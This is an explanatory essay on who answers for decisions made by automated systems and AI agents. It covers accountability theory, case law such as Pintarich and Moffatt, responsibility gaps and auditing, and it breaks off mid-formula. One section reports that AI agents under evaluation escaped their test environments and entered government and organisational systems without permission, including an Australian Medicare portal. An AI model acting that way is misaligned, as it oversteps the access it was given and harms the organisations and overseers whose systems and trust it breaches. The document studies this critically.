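# Accountability and Review When an Automated System Decides on Someone's Behalf

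## What does it mean to answer for a decision that a machine made?

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions that people would otherwise make, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, whether a driver keeps an account with a ride-hailing firm, or whether a company accepts a contract. Accountability means that somebody has to explain such a decision to a body that can ask questions and act on the answers. It is hard to apply to automated decisions because a system cannot appear before a tribunal, lose its job or pay compensation. People have to answer for the decision instead, and often they never saw the case. Lawyers, political scientists and computer scientists have all worked on this problem. They disagree, among other things, about whether a reviewer should examine the grounds of a decision or check how decisions turn out.

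In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency runs a system that decides 100,000 claims a year, granting 80,000 and refusing 20,000. Its errors are 2,000 refusals of claimants who qualified and 800 grants to claimants who did not.

That makes 2,800 errors, or 2.8% of all decisions. One refusal in ten is a mistake, compared with one grant in a hundred, so someone holding a refusal letter has more reason to doubt the decision than the overall rate suggests. Of the 81,200 claimants who qualified (the 79,200 whom the system rightly paid and the 2,000 whom it turned away), it wrongly refused about 2.5%. These numbers are hypothetical, and a real agency would have to review its files to learn its own.

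### Who acts for whom

The agency here is the principal, the body in whose name a decision is issued and who must answer for it. The system is the automated decider because its output settles the matter on the principal's behalf. The claimant is the affected person, someone whose rights or interests the decision changes.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on handing work to AI systems, defines delegation as a series of choices about who does which task, together with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. It is doubtful that accountability can pass to a machine. An agency can give a system the authority to refuse claims, but accountability requires someone a tribunal can question.

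The agency's own authority is delegated. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparison of 17 West European countries since 1945, traces this delegation through four stages: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. Automation adds further links, usually from the agency to a vendor and from the vendor to the system it supplies. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed AI uses at US federal agencies for which the agencies gave details of development. Political scientists call the party that delegates at each link a principal. The principal that matters to the claimant is the agency, because the refusal is issued in its name.

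A private chain can be much shorter. A user or a company gives an instruction to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can take actions such as filling in forms, sending messages or placing orders. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes such an agent as a proxy inside the user's account, with no right of its own to be there. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) also compares AI agents to human agents and applies the limit that agency law puts on them. If the agent does something the user did not authorise, such as collecting data to train its maker's models, it has broken the relationship and done wrong.

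The agent may extend this chain by passing part of its task to another agent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that it then becomes harder to track who authorised what, and under which conditions. According to the paper, a principal can contain this problem by delegating only some of its own permissions, making them valid only in certain circumstances, or limiting how many times agents may pass them on.

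The same paper borrows three roles from contract law: the delegator who assigns a duty, the delegate who performs it, and the obligee who is entitled to the performance. A benefits claimant resembles an obligee, because the agency owes her a decision. Many people affected by AI agents have no such standing. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. That passenger gave no instruction and may not know whose agent it was.

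### The parts of accountability

Many writers on automated decisions start from a definition of accountability that Mark Bovens gave in 2007 in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens was studying whether European Union institutions answered to anyone. He found that the word was used so loosely that it could mean almost any kind of good government, so he narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

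Suppose the agency's system refuses a claimant because it counted wages from a job she had already left.

The actor is the agency, but many people contributed to the decision. The vendor's engineers wrote the rule that matches wage records to claims, an official approved it, and a minister wanted faster decisions. Some of them have since moved on. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, call its head to account for everything, hold any member answerable for the whole, or weigh each person's own contribution. He considers the last approach the most morally adequate for punishment. For the claimant, though, treating the agency as one actor is the only practical course, because she cannot find out who contributed to the error.

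The forum could be a tribunal, court, audit office, ombudsman or parliament. Bovens adds professional bodies, which judge their own members, and, more hesitantly, interest groups and clients. Each asks for different information and applies different standards, so an agency can satisfy its auditors and still lose in court. The claimant herself is usually not a forum, because she can complain to the agency but can't impose anything on it. For much the same reason, Bovens leaves open whether arrangements such as client panels amount to full accountability.

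The duty to explain requires the agency to justify its decision as well as provide information. A press release about faster claims would not meet this duty. The agency must tell the tribunal that it relied on a particular wage record, and why it thought the record was good enough to justify refusing someone. Questioning allows the tribunal to ask when the record last changed and whether anyone showed it to the claimant. Judgement is the tribunal's finding that the refusal was wrong.

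Consequences follow, in this case a new decision and payment of the missing money. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, since a forum may well approve of what it hears. He also avoids the word "sanctions", because ombudsmen often lack formal powers but still obtain redress. An ombudsman who finds fault may have to rely on parliament to press the minister, who then presses the agency.

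The system fills none of these roles. It can store the records that the agency needs for its explanation, and a modern system can also draft the explanation, but software cannot face consequences from a tribunal. The nearest person or organisation above it in the chain therefore has to give the account.

People often confuse accountability with responsibility and liability. Responsibility concerns whose task something was, or whose fault. An engineer may be responsible for a bad matching rule and never have to explain it to anyone. Bovens points out that French, German and Dutch, among other languages, have no exact equivalent for the English distinction between accountability and responsibility. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty, and a party can meet it without explaining anything, as when an insurer settles a claim. Who is liable for an automated decision is a separate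 legal question.

Transparency is the availability of information. The benefits agency could publish its code and error rates and still answer to nobody, because no particular body would have the job of examining them. Bovens treats openness as a precondition of accountability. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a similar point about what he calls scrutability, which he divides into whether outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and whether they can identify the official or institution responsible for it. An agency might meet either condition without the other.

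People can have plenty of information about what an AI agent did but little accountability for it. Shi and DiFranzo looked for descriptions of controls in 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. They found records of the agent's actions clearly visible in 37 documents, but a way for a user or an affected person to contest an action clearly visible in only one. They chose documents rich in technical detail instead of a representative sample, and developers may have complaint procedures that they don't describe in public, so these counts don't measure how many agents lack such procedures. The counts fit their argument that a log is evidence for an accountability procedure but cannot replace one.

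### What kind of system, and does it decide?

Automated decision systems come in three broad kinds, and the principal has different things to explain for each. A fixed-rule system applies conditions that people wrote down, such as refusing any claimant with savings above a limit. Anyone with the rule and the data can reproduce the result by hand.

A statistical model estimates something from past cases, such as the chance that a claim is fraudulent, and the agency chooses the score at which it will act. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, distinguishes two generations of these models in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024). In traditional statistical methods, people select the variables and can point to the weight of each one. Learning algorithms find their own patterns in the data and don't provide a list of variables and weights. He mentions a Home Office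 tool that gave visa applications a risk rating, and an algorithm the Department for Work and Pensions used to pick benefit claims to investigate.

A language-model agent works through a task in several steps and makes changes along the way. In the benefits agency, it might write to an employer, read the reply, update the file and close the claim. The principal must then account for each of these actions, any of which may have caused harm. The software around the model sets the agent's permissions and keeps its records, so the same model's actions can be easy to account for in one office and nearly impossible to account for in another.

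In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) define automated decision-making to include both systems that make a decision and systems that produce information on which a person bases one, wholly or in part. They contrast this with the European Union's data protection regulation, which reserves its higher standards for decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects.

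*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to public services.

What counts as a principal basis is open to argument. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) told agencies to look at what actually supplied the justification for a decision. On this view, if an official approves the machine's output without examining the underlying record, that output is still the principal basis, regardless of what is written on the form. Critics think the definition leaves out too many uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025,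 per OMB* reported that agencies had determined that 110 uses were not high-impact, although policy presumed they were. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told the outlet that the definition was "extremely narrow", and the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler suggested simply asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Kupor's reading is hard to fault as a principle, but it depends on a record that the agency itself writes. In the invented agency, nobody looks at a claim before the decision goes out, so the system makes the decision under any of these tests.

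The same federal policy produces the best available count of such systems. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses, 445 of them high-impact, and Caputo cites the same figures from the April 2026 update of the official inventory. The sources disagree on other details. Government Executive counts 56 reporting agencies and 105% growth in a year, while Brookings counts 41 agencies and 69% growth from a higher 2024 total. The inventory excludes the Defense Department and includes plans, pilots and retired systems. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* puts the number deployed or piloted at 1,818.

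These figures also count systems rather than decisions, and one system may decide 100,000 cases a year while another decides none. Britain has no comparable total, but the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making there as of 2025. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the US inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards (testing, monitoring and appeals).

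### Audit, appeal and judicial review

Review is any examination of a decision after the fact by someone other than the decider. Three forms matter most for automated decisions.

| Form | Who starts it | What it examines | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | An audit office, a regulator or the principal itself, with or without a complaint | A system's work over many decisions | Usually nothing directly; the auditor reports and recommends |
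| Appeal | The affected person | One decision, including whether it was correct | The appeal body can replace the decision |
| Judicial review | Usually the affected person, by applying to a court | Whether the decision was lawful, fairly made and rational | The court can set the decision aside and have the principal decide again |

The claimant with the outdated wage record would normally appeal. If she wins, she gets her money, but the other 1,999 people the system wrongly refused get nothing unless they appeal too. Few people challenge a decision to pay them, so the 800 mistaken grants will hardly ever reach an appeal body, and an audit is needed to find those mistakes.

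In English judicial review, as Sales describes it, the court decides whether the authority stayed within its legal powers, followed a fair procedure, and reached a result within the range of reasonable responses. It does not decide whether the claimant should have had the benefit, though outsiders often assume it does. The judge ordinarily hears no witnesses and orders no disclosure of documents, relying instead on the authority's duty to give a full and candid account of the relevant facts.

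A claimant can therefore win in court and still end up with nothing. If the agency never let her comment on the evidence against her, the court may set the refusal aside, but the agency may then hear her properly and lawfully refuse her again. Someone among the 2,000 can also lose in court if the agency acted fairly and reasonably on evidence that was wrong. But if the court rules that a rule the system applies to everybody is unlawful, the agency may have to reopen thousands of refusals that nobody had challenged.

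## Who is legally responsible when an automated system decides?

A court reviewing a refusal of benefits first has to establish whose decision it was and whether the law allowed that person to decide by machine. Public bodies have only the powers that the law gives them, and statutes usually assign decisions to a minister or a particular official. A private company needs no such permission to automate, so disputes are normally about whether its system's acts bind it and whether it must pay for the harm they cause.

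### Can an official delegate to software?

Someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it further (*delegatus non potest delegare*). If Parliament gives a power to one body, letting another decide would defeat Parliament's choice. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board had the power to discipline dockworkers but left it to the port manager to suspend them. The English Court of Appeal held the suspensions invalid because the board could not delegate that power to him.

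Central government could not work if the rule against delegation applied to it strictly, since a minister would have to decide every benefit claim personally. The Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). A wartime official had requisitioned a food factory, and its owners objected that the people who legally held the power had never considered the matter. Lord Greene rejected the objection because ministers have so many functions that officials must exercise most of them. Under this Carltona principle, the law treats an official's decision as the minister's own, so no power has been delegated. The minister still answers to Parliament, including for giving important work to someone too junior to do it.

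Sales warns against assuming that the benefits agency's system can be treated as another official. The Carltona principle covers properly authorised officers in the minister's department, and it may not extend to a computer program. A statute that lets a minister delegate to another person may not permit delegation to software either. Legislators often wrote these powers without considering automation, even in modern statutes.

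The answer probably depends on how much the system does. A clerk who adds up a claimant's savings with a calculator has not delegated anything to it. A program that refuses claims without an official looking at them is much closer to the port manager. Sales thinks the legal power to automate may not be a significant issue when an active human decision-maker uses the system as an aid, though whether that person really decides is a separate question. In *Administrative law and the machines of government*, Cobbe (2019) wrote that there was no clear understanding of how English administrative law would apply to decisions by machine learning. Five years later, Sales still listed the basic question of whether the output is legally a "decision" among those that courts will have to face.

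He suggests ways for a court to hold the authority answerable. It could reason that whoever sets a cause in motion is responsible for its effect. An authority that installs an algorithm has settled in advance how it will treat an unknown number of people, so those decisions remain its own. A court could also borrow from the law on outsourcing and hold that an authority should not give a machine any function too important to give to a private contractor.

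Sales draws another analogy, with duties of care that a public authority cannot pass on. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority could owe a pupil such a duty during a swimming lesson run by a contractor. Sales suggests that an authority might similarly remain liable for an automated system's negligent performance.

Whether an authority is answerable for automated decisions is a separate question from whether it had the power to decide by automated means. An agency could be responsible for 100,000 automated decisions without having had lawful authority to make any of them.

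### Pintarich and the letter nobody had read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a computer-generated letter from the tax office contained a decision. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. By November 2014 he owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest.

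An officer in Hobart, Ian Celantano, handled the request and spoke to both men. On 8 December he entered some details into a template, and the office's system generated and sent a letter that he had not read. The office agreed in the letter to accept A$839,115.43, supposedly including the interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich gave his bank a copy, borrowed the money and paid on time.

The tax office later denied that it had cancelled the interest, and in May 2016 it agreed to cancel only a small part of it. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again. All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that his payment would settle the whole debt, but he lost by two to one.

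Justices Moshinsky and Derrington took their test from an earlier immigration case. To make a decision, someone must reach a conclusion through a mental process and then perform some outward act that makes it final. The letter could serve as the outward act, but Celantano testified that he had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much, and he had only meant to give Pintarich time to pay the tax. No other official had considered the request, so in the majority's view the office had not decided to cancel the interest.

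Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that people usually think before they decide, but warned that this assumption was quickly becoming outdated because government departments already made decisions in bulk by computer. He would have asked whether the officer acted within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, had the request in front of him and intended to send a letter. Kerr compared the case to one in which an official dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking, and so cannot later disown it.

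The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and that people might not be able to rely on letters from government agencies, but thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare because agencies increasingly depended on automated systems, and on this point he seems right.

At the benefits agency, no official reaches a conclusion about any claim. If a court applied the majority's test strictly, none of the 100,000 letters would contain a decision. The 2,000 people wrongly refused might benefit, because their claims would still be open. But the agency could also disown any of its 80,000 grants. Worse, where a tribunal can hear an appeal only against a "decision", a claimant might have nothing to appeal against.

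The judgment is limited, because the majority described the test as a general statement that might not suit every issue and stressed that the letter was open to more than one reading. They also expected an agency to produce evidence if it claimed that a letter did not reflect anyone's conclusion. Pintarich tried to add arguments based on contract and on estoppel, which can stop a person from going back on a statement that someone else relied on. The court refused because he had not raised them at trial, so someone else with a similar letter might succeed by raising them then.

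Even so, Kerr's approach suits automated agencies better, because the recipient of a letter can see what it says and who sent it, but only the agency knows whether anyone considered the decision.

### Statutes that treat the computer's output as the official's

Legislatures can avoid much of this by providing for computer decisions in the statute. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998, which Cobbe cites, allows a computer to make decisions that belong to the Secretary of State, provided that an officer is responsible for operating it. Kerr pointed to an Australian example, the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a program's decisions as the agency's own. Lawyers call these clauses deeming provisions because the law deems the output to be an official's decision, whether or not an official thought about it. The claimant then has a decision to challenge and an official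 or agency to hold responsible for it.

A deeming provision doesn't make an automated decision lawful in other respects. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that began about ten years ago, averaged people's annual income to claim back welfare payments, and many of the debts did not exist. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was unlawful. If the method for calculating a debt is unlawful, it makes no difference whether an official or a computer applies it.

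Deeming is also awkward when a statute calls for judgement. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), guidance from the lawyers who draft Australian federal bills, gives examples such as deciding whether someone is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts. Senate committees look for clauses that would automate such decisions. They also check whether a system might apply criteria inflexibly when the law requires officials to consider each case on its merits.

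Drafters also have to provide for corrections. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells agencies to consider, before they ask for a bill, whether the affected person can appeal against an official's decision that replaces a computer's.

### Australian reform in 2026

The Robodebt royal commission called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. In 2026 the government had still not introduced a bill. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General was responsible for developing the framework, as one of five government priorities on AI safety.

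Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal agencies, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), a page on Chaney's website, says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards.

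A government bill would extend automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, by letting computers make "evaluative determinations". iTnews reports that this term includes exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. The law would in effect treat a computer as having gone through the mental process that the Pintarich majority could not find. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that people would find it harder to get an automated decision reviewed.

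In aged care, by contrast, the Senate passed a bill that would let human assessors override a tool that classified how much support older people would receive. The lower house had not passed the bill when iTnews reported on it.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australian privacy law must include key details of their automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). The disclosure tells people that a machine is involved but does not settle who had the power to decide.

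These statutes matter more in Australia than in many other countries because, as Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, Australia has no federal human rights charter. A Dutch court struck down, on human rights grounds, an automated system for detecting welfare fraud, but someone who challenges an Australian federal system has to rely on ordinary administrative law.

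### When a company's system speaks or trades

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a flight to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the discount after travelling. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused Moffatt's claim.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a British Columbia small-claims tribunal that it was not liable for what its website chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site more reliable than another.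 It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

This decision does not bind other courts, and the airline offered little evidence about how the chatbot worked. But the decision applies ordinary negligence law, which requires a company to take reasonable care over the information it publishes to customers, whatever technology it uses.

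Responsibility is harder to assign when it depends on what a party knew. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) concerned cryptocurrency trades made by software. Quoine ran a trading platform in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that one of its directors had written. After an oversight at Quoine, the platform stopped receiving outside prices. It then automatically closed out other customers' positions, which made them buy ether from B2C2 at ten bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. The director had set the ten-bitcoin price as a fallback for when there were too few orders to set a price. Quoine noticed the trades the next day and cancelled them, and B2C2 sued.

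Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake. This defence requires one party to be mistaken about a basic term of the contract and the other to know it. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always did the same thing with the same input, so Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's knowledge. The judges considered what he knew or believed from the time he wrote the program until it made the trades, and found that he had not known anyone would be trading by mistake. A majority also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the platform would work, and that nobody was mistaken about the price in the contract. The defence failed, and B2C2 won damages.

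Lord Mance, in dissent, thought that any reasonable trader who learned of these trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. In his view, B2C2 should not have been able to keep the profit merely because no human was watching. The majority's approach is easy to apply to a fixed-rule system but fits a learning system badly, because the programmer may have no idea what the system will eventually offer. The trial judge had noted that the law would have to develop for computers with something like a mind of their own.

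The case contrasts oddly with Pintarich, because computers can bind two companies to a trade that nobody thought about, but a government agency might not be bound by its own letter if nobody thought about it.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute creates no new liability. The injured person must still prove the claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or argue that someone else was at fault. The statute therefore doesn't settle how a developer and the company using its product should divide the damages.

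An AI vendor may sometimes share legal responsibility with its customer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v Workday*. In 2024, a US federal court in that case allowed a claim to proceed that the vendor of a tool for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. The court did not decide whether the vendor was liable.

### Can anyone deceive an automated payer?

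Sometimes the principal is the one who loses money. Between 2012 and 2015, Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, paid about £1.4 billion on 4,170 claims for dividend tax refunds. Traders had transferred shares around the dividend date so that more than one party could reclaim tax that had been paid only once. SKAT sued in England for fraud. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), an account of *SKAT v Solo Capital* by the law firm Dechert, describes why SKAT lost at trial.

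To win, SKAT had to show that it had relied on a false statement. The employee who processed the claims had no duty to analyse them, so no person had relied on their contents. English law accepts that an owner can rely on information through a computer system if the owner designed it to pay on the basis that the information was true. SKAT produced no evidence that it had designed its system this way. The system paid whenever someone submitted a correctly completed form. The judge found that the traders had exploited the system without deceiving SKAT, and that SKAT's controls, which he described as "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent", had caused the losses.

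This makes the principal bear the loss from a careless design. A statement on a form can matter even if nobody reads it, but the principal must be able to prove that its system depended on the statement being true. The benefits agency could face the same difficulty if it sued for fraud against some of the 800 people it wrongly paid, though a statute might let it recover the money without proving deceit. The Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027, so the trial judgment may not be final.

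### Agents that create further agents

In all these cases, a person or company chose to run the system. But an AI agent may create other agents and pass work to them, and the person who gave the original instruction may never learn that they exist. If one of these later agents orders goods or damages someone's records, who is legally responsible?

The simplest answer is that whoever set the first agent to work is responsible. The programs in between are not legal persons, so they cannot be defendants, and the reasoning in Moffatt and Quoine places responsibility on the company that used them. The company may argue that it never authorised its agent to create others. That might matter in a contract dispute, where the other side normally has to show that the agent had authority or appeared to have it. The argument is weaker against someone who was harmed without ever dealing with the company.

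In practice, that company can be hard to identify. Blycha and colleagues write that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. If agents from several companies cooperate, a court may also have to decide how much each company contributed. Blycha and colleagues call this a "legal attribution gap" and propose a register that ties every agent to a legal person. Because they are promoting their own design, their claim that economies will need something like it should be treated with some caution. They also say it is unsettled whether whoever deploys the first agent should be strictly liable (liable without fault) for everything a whole group of agents does.

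### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that the problem goes deeper than finding the right defendant. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine learns from experience, its maker and operator may no longer be able to predict what it will do, and that it would be unjust to hold them responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if that person could foresee it and had control over it.
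2. Nobody can foresee or control the particular output of a learning system.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for that output.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "responsible" means the same thing throughout. The obvious reply to premise 2 is that people control whether to deploy the system, what it may do and when to switch it off, and that they can foresee a good deal. The benefits agency could not have known that it would refuse this particular claimant by mistake, but it chose to send the letters without testing its system, which would have shown that roughly one refusal in ten was wrong.

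Negligence law requires defendants to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it will happen. Blycha and colleagues argue that an AI agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the risk that its deployer should foresee. They report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 on a related theory, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on that claim.

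Control over deployment only partly defeats premise 2. A system might cause a kind of harm that no reasonable test would have revealed, and in a long chain of companies, each may control so little that none could have prevented the result. Premise 1 matters more in these cases.

Premise 1 is false as a statement about legal liability. A delivery firm has to pay when its driver carelessly injures a cyclist at work, even if the managers did everything right and could not have predicted the accident. Courts justify this rule, called vicarious liability, partly by arguing that whoever profits from an activity should bear its risks. The same reasoning seems to apply to a company that replaces the driver with a machine.

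Vicarious liability does not apply directly to software, because it requires that an employee did something wrong, and software cannot be negligent when it owes nobody a duty of care. Courts would have to extend the rule by analogy, as Sales suggests for public authorities, or legislatures would have to impose strict liability. The law can hold people liable for outcomes they did not foresee or control, but it does not yet do so for every automated decision.

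Premise 1 also fails for accountability in Bovens's sense. A minister has to answer to Parliament for decisions by officials she has never met. That duty comes with the office and doesn't depend on her having foreseen a particular mistake. The head of the benefits agency can likewise have a duty to explain its refusals, change the system and put things right. This duty may achieve little if the office-holder has no records to explain the decisions or no power to change anything, and ministers may also be glad to blame the system. These problems don't show that nobody can answer, but they are reasons to give the office-holder the necessary records and power.

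The remaining part of Matthias's argument concerns blame. People who suffer serious harm often want to find someone who deserves punishment for it. John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that harm by robots may leave no proper target for that wish. Compensation and explanations don't fully satisfy it. If everyone involved took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable, it may be right to blame nobody, as with some accidents that involve no machine. Such cases are probably much rarer than Matthias's argument implies, because most organisations know that their systems make mistakes.

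### Blame on the nearest operator

In practice, too much blame may be as great a danger as too little. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish studied how people assign blame after accidents with automated systems, and found that it can fall on a human operator who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

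One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. This misled the operators, who made the situation worse and received much of the early blame. She also examined the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation they rarely practised. Case studies like these can show how blame gets misplaced, but not how often.

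A later case fits her description in part. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But federal investigators had also criticised Uber's safety management and its supervision of drivers, and Uber was still responsible for those failings.

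The benefits agency could produce the same pattern by hiring a clerk to approve 400 refusals a day. If a refusal was wrong, the clerk's name would be on the file, but not the names of the people who set the quota and bought the system. A rule that every decision must have a named official can therefore do harm unless that official has real power over the system.

### OpenAI answers to an Australian committee

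In October 2026, OpenAI had to account publicly for something that nobody at the company had told its AI agent to do. During an evaluation in June, the agent, an unreleased model, had entered several Australian government websites, including a private portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI said the model had not reached personal health records.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reported in September that a parliamentary inquiry had summoned the heads of both companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, spoke for the company at the hearing in Sydney on 6 October and began with an apology.

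Much of the criticism concerned the delay. OpenAI learned in August that its model had entered the portal on 18 June, but it did not tell the government until 10 September, when it sent an email to a publicly listed address. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that Kwon was asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers. He replied that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical counterparts. He admitted that this was a mistake and that the breach itself should not have happened.

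Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties at once in future, even before it fully understood an incident. The company was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. He told the committee that OpenAI had reported another incident to the New South Wales government the previous week, within 48 hours, and would support a legal duty to disclose such incidents.

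Kwon called the breaches accidental but accepted that OpenAI should have handled its responsibilities better, and he did not try to shift responsibility to the agent. Because accountability was attached to a role, the committee could demand an explanation without first finding an employee who had foreseen the breach. The hearing also showed how much control a company can keep when it answers to a parliament. OpenAI chose who would appear, and the committee relied largely on the company's account of what its agent had done.

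The committee could question OpenAI but had no power to fine it for the breach. Later in the year, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the government planned a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, including on companies that fail to report incidents quickly. A government review also suggested a new crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a model does harm and the company that developed it did not take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company's precautions were inadequate, but might not have to prove that anyone there foresaw what the model would do.

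## How can an automated decision system be audited?

The Australian committee had to rely largely on OpenAI's account because the company held the records. Auditors of any automated system face the same difficulty, and they cannot examine what nobody recorded. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's rival Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their test environment. Anthropic could do this only because it had kept the transcripts. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had entered real organisations' systems without permission.

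If a benefits agency keeps only copies of the letters it sent, an auditor can count 20,000 refusals but can't tell which 2,000 were wrong. To find those, the auditor needs the wage records, rules and settings that the system used on the day of each decision.

### What should an agency record?

Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process "reviewable" if the people who run it keep records that let others assess it later. They took the idea from English administrative law, in which courts generally examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. They think researchers have concentrated too much on explaining models, when the fault often lies in a system's purpose or in the assumptions of the people who bought it.

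Their framework divides a system's life into four stages. During commissioning, the agency should record what it wants the system to do, what it expects to go wrong, and what it has agreed with the vendor, including any right to inspect the product. While the developers build the model, they should record where the data came from, how they filled in missing values, which methods they tried and dropped, and how the model performed in tests. Once the system is making decisions, the agency needs a record of each case's inputs and outputs, the software version, what any staff involved saw on their screens, and what happened to the claimant afterwards. In the investigation stage, it should record the audits themselves and what it disclosed to whom.

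Any of these stages might explain the 2,000 wrongful refusals. The minister may have set a speed target that left no time to check wage records, the developers may have tested the system only on people with steady jobs, or the wage data feed may have broken down in March. An auditor could probably find the broken feed from a log of inputs and outputs, but would find the target only in the minutes of a meeting. Cobbe and colleagues think that organisations often fail to keep such minutes because it doesn't occur to anyone that an auditor might want them.

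The records must also show what actually happened. An operating manual that requires staff to check every unusual case is not evidence that they did. But an agency that records everything will spend heavily on storage, collect much private information about claimants, and give its auditors too many files to review. Cobbe and colleagues therefore ask for records that are accurate, proportionate, understandable and relevant to the body receiving the account.

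By design, the framework lets whoever runs the system decide exactly what to record. This makes the framework adaptable, but an agency that chooses its own records can leave out the embarrassing ones. A stricter approach starts with the conclusion an auditor has to reach and works backwards to the records needed to support it.

### Five conditions for a sound verdict

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, take this approach to AI agents, though it also works for simpler systems. They write the result of an audit as

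V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

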